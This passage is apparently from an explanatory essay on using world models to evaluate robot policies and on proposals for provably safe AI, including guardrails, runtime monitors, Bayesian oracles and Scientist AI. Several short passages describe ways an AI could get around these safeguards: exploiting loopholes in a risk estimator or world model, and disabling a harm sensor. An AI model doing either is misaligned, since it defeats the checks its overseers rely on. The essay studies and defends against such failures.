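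DreamTrue's predicted success rate was 40.4%, close to the true rate of 40%. It predicted the wrong outcome for 23 episodes, but the rates matched because the 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancelled out. The errors might not cancel for a policy that fails more often, because there would be more failures to mistake for successes.

This was also an easier test than Veo's, because the policies did not act on the generated images. Both models received the full sequence of actions from each episode, which can reveal the outcome. For example, a robot that misses a cup will often reach for it again, so the second reach is evidence that the first one missed. When a policy acts inside the video model and the model wrongly shows the first grasp succeeding, the policy may carry on as if it were holding the cup.

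### Failing for the right reason

To improve a policy, a developer needs to know why it fails, which a success rate does not show. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven video models reproduce why policies fail, at what stage they fail, and which changes in a scene cause the failure. Their main experiment used five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, with a conventional simulator as the reference. They ran each policy 50 times per task in the simulator, and also ran it inside each video model from the same starting scenes. Experts then labelled the failures.

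The researchers also ran the simulator a second time because some results vary by chance. The table gives the correlation between each model's results and the simulator's across the five policies, calculated within each task and then averaged.

| Compared with the simulator | Success rate | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, second run | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
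| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 |

DW05 was much better than the others for comparing policies' success rates, but almost useless for comparing where policies fail. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of episodes and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would work on placing, even though the main problem was grasping.

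The models were also inaccurate about the type of failure. The experts distinguished planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On average, the models' frequencies for these two types were off by 16 to 34 percentage points, while the two runs of the simulator differed by 6 points.

For the third test, Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to an object's position, angle or size that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. They chose 60 such changes, then measured the drops again with fresh runs, so luck in the original selection can't explain the results. The models underestimated how much the success rate changed in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and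 the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

Success bias probably contributes to this, since turning failures into successes also shrinks the difference between easy and hard conditions. But it can't explain why some models predicted a rise. Those models may not represent how the angle affects the grasp.

### Correlations that mix tasks

The correlations in *WorldFailBench* are far below those that developers report for their own models. This may be partly because many of the developers' studies pool results from different tasks. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time at an easy task, and 20% and 10% at a hard one. A model predicts 80% and 90% for the easy task, and 10% and 20% for the hard one. It ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the correlation across the four results is 0.96 because it correctly predicts higher success rates on the easy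 task. Tests that compare plans from different starting states are easier for a similar reason.

Ctrl-World's correlation has varied widely between tests. It was 0.86 in Li and colleagues' study, across 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, and 0.33 in Wang and colleagues' study, across 12 combinations of policy and task on real robots. It was 0.17 in *WorldFailBench*, which compares policies only within the same task. The studies also differed in their policies, tasks and how they adapted the model, so pooling results across tasks may explain only part of the gap.

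Veo's main result avoids this problem because every policy was evaluated on the same 80 combinations. This makes it more informative for choosing between policies than a pooled correlation of the same size.

### Correcting the model with real trials

A developer doesn't have to choose between simulated and real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and scalable robot policy evaluation with imperfect simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The method, known as prediction-powered inference, estimates the real success rate as

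(average of many simulated trials) + (average of real minus simulated results on paired trials).

Suppose a policy attempts 100 randomly chosen scenes both on the robot and in a video model. It succeeds in 62 real trials and 50 simulated ones, so the model underestimates its success rate by 12 percentage points. In the video model alone, the policy attempts 2,000 other scenes from the same source and succeeds in 48% of them. Adding the 12 points gives a corrected estimate of 60% for its real success rate.

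The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the model's result matches the real one in the same scene. If they differ in 16 of the 100 paired scenes, the 95% interval is about ±7.8 points. The 100 real trials alone would give ±9.5 points, and it would take about 149 real trials to reach ±7.8. But if the model's results were no better than coin tosses, the corrected interval would be about ±14 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the model.

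These figures use a normal approximation, whereas Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples. Either way, the correction removes the model's average bias, whatever its size or cause, so the developer does not have to trust the video. The interval is wider when the model is poor, but it is still valid. Doubly robust estimation corrects a model of patients in much the same way.

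The guarantee applies only to the kinds of scenes used in the paired trials, so a correction measured on bowls of fruit may not hold for scissors. The guarantee also applies to only one policy at a time. If a new version fails in different ways, the video model's estimate may be off by a different amount, and the developer will need new paired trials.

### Hazards found and hazards missed

Even a few real trials may be unacceptable in dangerous situations, so Choromanski and colleagues also used Veo to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated pictures of a table with a hazard on it, each paired with a request that the robot could carry out safely or unsafely. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, discarded scenes in which the danger did not depend on both the picture and the request.

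In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand beside the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the researchers set up both scenes with real props, the policy behaved as predicted.

A predicted hazard is useful even if the model is often wrong, because a careful test with props can confirm it, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. The video also doesn't have to be accurate to the end. If the robot really does close the laptop on the scissors, the policy is unsafe whether or not Veo correctly shows what happens to the screen.

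Finding no hazards is much weaker evidence, just as the hospital records could show that Pulse's predictions were wrong but could not establish that they were right. Suppose a policy behaves safely in 300 randomly generated scenes. If the video model would reveal every hazard, the developer could be 95% confident that the policy is unsafe in at most about 1% of such scenes. If the model would reveal only one hazard in ten, that limit would rise to about 10%. Success bias makes missed hazards more likely, because the model may show a safe delivery when the robot would actually drop the glass. Measuring how many hazards the model misses would require real-world tests of the policy in scenes where the model predicts no danger. Choromanski and colleagues' examples confirm hazards that Veo predicted, so they do not measure how many it misses.

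Even a model that revealed every hazard in the generated scenes would miss any hazard they left out. For example, a search limited to objects on a table would not show what the policy does when a child pulls on the robot's arm.

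## Proposals to prove an AI system safe relative to a world model

Tests of a robot cover only the scenes someone thought to try, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation a world model allows. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems around such proofs. Their approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

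### What the proof covers

Suppose the specification for a warehouse robot is that it must never hit a person standing in its path. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and detects people 0.6 metres away. According to the world model, it starts braking after 0.1 seconds and then slows by at least 3 metres per second every second. It covers 0.15 metres before braking and at most 1.5²/(2 × 3), or 0.375 metres, while braking, for a total of at most 0.525 metres, so it always stops in time. If oil on the floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 0.9 metres and hits the person, even though the proof is mathematically valid, because the proof's assumption about braking is false.

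Many guarantees are probabilistic. If the model is right, the chance of harm is at most some small number ε. If the model also has a chance w of being wrong where the system acts, the overall chance of harm could be as high as ε + w. When w is 1%, proving an ε of one in a billion instead of one in a million barely lowers this bound.

A model that is only slightly wrong can also undermine the guarantee, because its errors add up much as they do in the simulation lemma. If the average one-step error along the system's real path is e, the real chance of harm over T steps is at most ε + T·e. An error of 0.0001 per step therefore adds 10 percentage points to this bound over 1,000 steps. Engineers can't get e or w from the verifier, so they have to estimate them from data or other knowledge.

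### Allowing for errors in the model

One remedy is to prove safety for a set of models. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann wants modelling languages that can express both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put a probability on each possibility. For the robot, the set might include every braking rate from 1 to 3. To stop within 0.6 metres in every model, the robot could then travel at no more than 1.0 metre per second, compared with 1.6 if a braking rate of 3 were guaranteed.

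This conservative limit prevents the collision on the oily floor, but the proof doesn't show whether the engineers' range of braking rates is wide enough. If ice reduces the braking rate to 0.5, below that range, a robot travelling at 1.0 metre per second needs 1.1 metres to stop.

Established science can help engineers choose the range. At a constant braking rate, braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slow trials can help predict braking distances at untested speeds. Engineers can also reject a model that conflicts with a well-tested law before they build anything. But they can't predict from the laws of motion alone whether there will be ice on the floor tomorrow.

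For errors that remain, Ammann suggests checking incoming observations against the model while the system runs. One design combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers all three together. If the robot brakes at a rate of only 0.5 during a routine stop, the monitor can hand control to a backup that never exceeds 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, the robot can stop within 0.6 metres even if its braking rate is as low as 0.08.

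The warning comes in time if the robot's first stop on the ice is routine. If the first stop is for a person, the monitor detects the error only as the robot slides towards them. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes can't find an error about an action until the system has taken that action. A stricter monitor could block every action that the log doesn't cover. It would act before the harm, but the system could no longer use the model's predictions about untried actions.

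There must also be a safe action for the backup to take. Stopping a warehouse robot is usually harmless, but stopping a car on a motorway or withholding a drug from a patient with septic shock may not be.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, develop a version that keeps many theories of the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Suppose several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is correct, but it isn't known which. Their average estimate of a risk may be too low if most of the others give lower estimates than the correct theory. The highest estimate can't be too low, because the correct theory's estimate is among those considered.

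Engineers might have two theories about the right-hand corridor at the junction where the robot always turns left. Under the storeroom theory, the corridor is nearly always empty, and a right turn has a 0.1% chance of injuring someone. Under the staff theory, people often walk there, and the chance is 20%. The theories make identical predictions about left turns. Before seeing any data, the engineers give the storeroom theory a probability of 90% and the staff theory 10%.

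Both theories predict the same results for left turns, so their probabilities will still be 90% and 10% after a million left turns. The average risk of a right turn is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 5% would allow the right turn if it used this average, but block it if it used the staff theory's estimate of 20%. Blocking the turn is correct if the staff theory is true, but it makes the robot give up a safe route if the storeroom theory is true, which is the usual drawback of pessimism.

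When there are many theories, the guardrail needs a rule for deciding which are plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any kept theory predicts.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory has at least a 1 − δ chance of never being dropped. Whenever it stays in the set, the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the real risk. In the example, if the staff theory is true and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.005. The staff theory easily qualifies, because it has 10% of the total probability.

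Their simpler rule, for independent observations, multiplies each theory's probability by the risk it predicts and uses the theory with the highest product. With enough data, this theory's estimate is at least as high as the real risk. However, the proof requires every theory to predict different data, and the two corridor theories don't. If the staff theory had started with a probability of only 0.1%, its product would be 0.0002, compared with about 0.001 for the storeroom theory. The rule would then use the storeroom theory and put the risk at 0.1%, however many left turns the robot made.

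A different kind of evidence could distinguish the theories without a right turn. Suppose a floor plan labels the corridor as a storeroom, and this label is 19 times as likely if the storeroom theory is true. The odds in favour of that theory rise from 9:1 to 171:1, and the average risk falls to about 0.2%. This conclusion depends on how reliable the floor plan is.

### When the true theory is missing

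The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with an initial probability above zero. Suppose forklift trucks use the corridor and the real risk is 60%, but no candidate theory includes this possibility. The guardrail's highest estimate is still 20%, and more left turns won't correct it. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, their result for independent data can be adapted to the candidates closest to it. But "closest" here means predicting the most similar observations, and these theories may still be badly wrong about a right turn.

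A larger set of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it leaves less initial probability for each. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million. The guardrail must then account for very improbable theories, and some of them may predict harm from almost any action. The engineers also don't know which theory is true, so they can't confirm that their α is small enough.

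Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The average reward for each action depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which gives 1,024 candidate theories, and the true one is always among them. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The theorem guarantees a 95% chance that the estimates are never too low only if α is below 0.00005.

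A limit on the risk of each action may also permit a large total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If each of the 25 actions in a game carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion would be 93%.

The data can also leave it unclear what counts as harm. One theory may describe when harm occurs, and another when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities never change. An AI system guided only by the second theory would predict no harm from disabling the sensor. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the set and treating tampering as a harm, so that the system avoids even the first instance of tampering.

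### A guarantee about the predictor's motives

A more recent theorem, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different danger. The paper describes Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, which should keep it from developing goals of its own. A guardrail withholds an answer if the system estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

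The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm despite the guardrail. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with about the same training error, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance is then at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the limit is one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number in practice. A search could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it can't confirm the claim by finding none. The same is true of checking a simulator against hospital records.

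The theorem also measures danger using the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would derive from the data, which may differ from the real ones. In the corridor example, a predictor that estimates the risk of a right turn at 2.1% is perfectly accurate by this standard, even if the real risk is 20%. The paper acknowledges that the data may not contain enough information to recognise a hazard, and that its theorems don't settle whether it does. It also assumes that the causal laws behind future events already govern similar past ones, and that withholding an answer is the safer choice. The result is therefore an argument that the predictor has no hidden goals, but it isn't evidence that its world model is right about untried actions.

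### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that it needs accurate models of things nobody knows how to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies. Software is a much easier case, because the verifier can examine every line of a program. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attack, including on a crewed helicopter. But a helicopter could still crash even if its software had been proven to work as specified.

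The errors found in the Pulse simulator illustrate the difficulty, but many of them may have come from a second problem, wrong starting values. Even if a model's laws are perfect, its prediction can fail because nobody measured the patient's blood chemistry or noticed the person behind a door.

A third problem is model exploitation. A capable AI that searches widely may find plans that pass the verifier only because the world model is wrong about them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem, in which the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

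One reply is that a proof needs to bound only the harms in the specification. The proof about the braking robot doesn't require a model of why people walk through the warehouse. This approach works well for machines whose speed, force or access engineers can limit, but less well for an AI that writes persuasive messages or designs molecules, because the harm depends on how people or bodies respond.

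Ammann also expects AI agents to write models and proofs on a scale that human teams never could. People wouldn't have to trust the agents' reasoning, because a small, reliable program could check each proof. The program wouldn't verify the assumptions behind the proof, and Ammann says that people will need to audit those carefully. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest using partial theories, much as a cautious person imagines specific ways a plan could go wrong. That would make the calculations easier, but someone or something would still have to identify the relevant danger.

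Ammann says that in complex fields such as climate and epidemiology, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This concedes an important part of the objection, since a consistent model can still be wrong. The case for guarantees is strongest where a machine can cause harm in only a few ways, and engineers can measure and limit all of them.

### ARIA and LawZero in 2025 and 2026

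The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme described in *Safeguarded AI*, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. One of its aims was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a specification.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for those specialised systems to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity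 the main focus, although existing projects continued. One has modelled pharmaceutical supply chains using interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, now considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so it is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But it means we will probably learn little from the programme's first results about whether such guarantees hold outside software.

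LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, is developing Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI to block harmful actions by other AI systems. It also says its safety case isn't an absolute guarantee and doesn't cover honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the predictor's answers.

Parts of the design are unfinished. The training data must distinguish between "someone claimed X" and "X is true", so that the system can learn from human writing without treating every claim as a fact. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what the process for drawing this distinction must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm for it. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.
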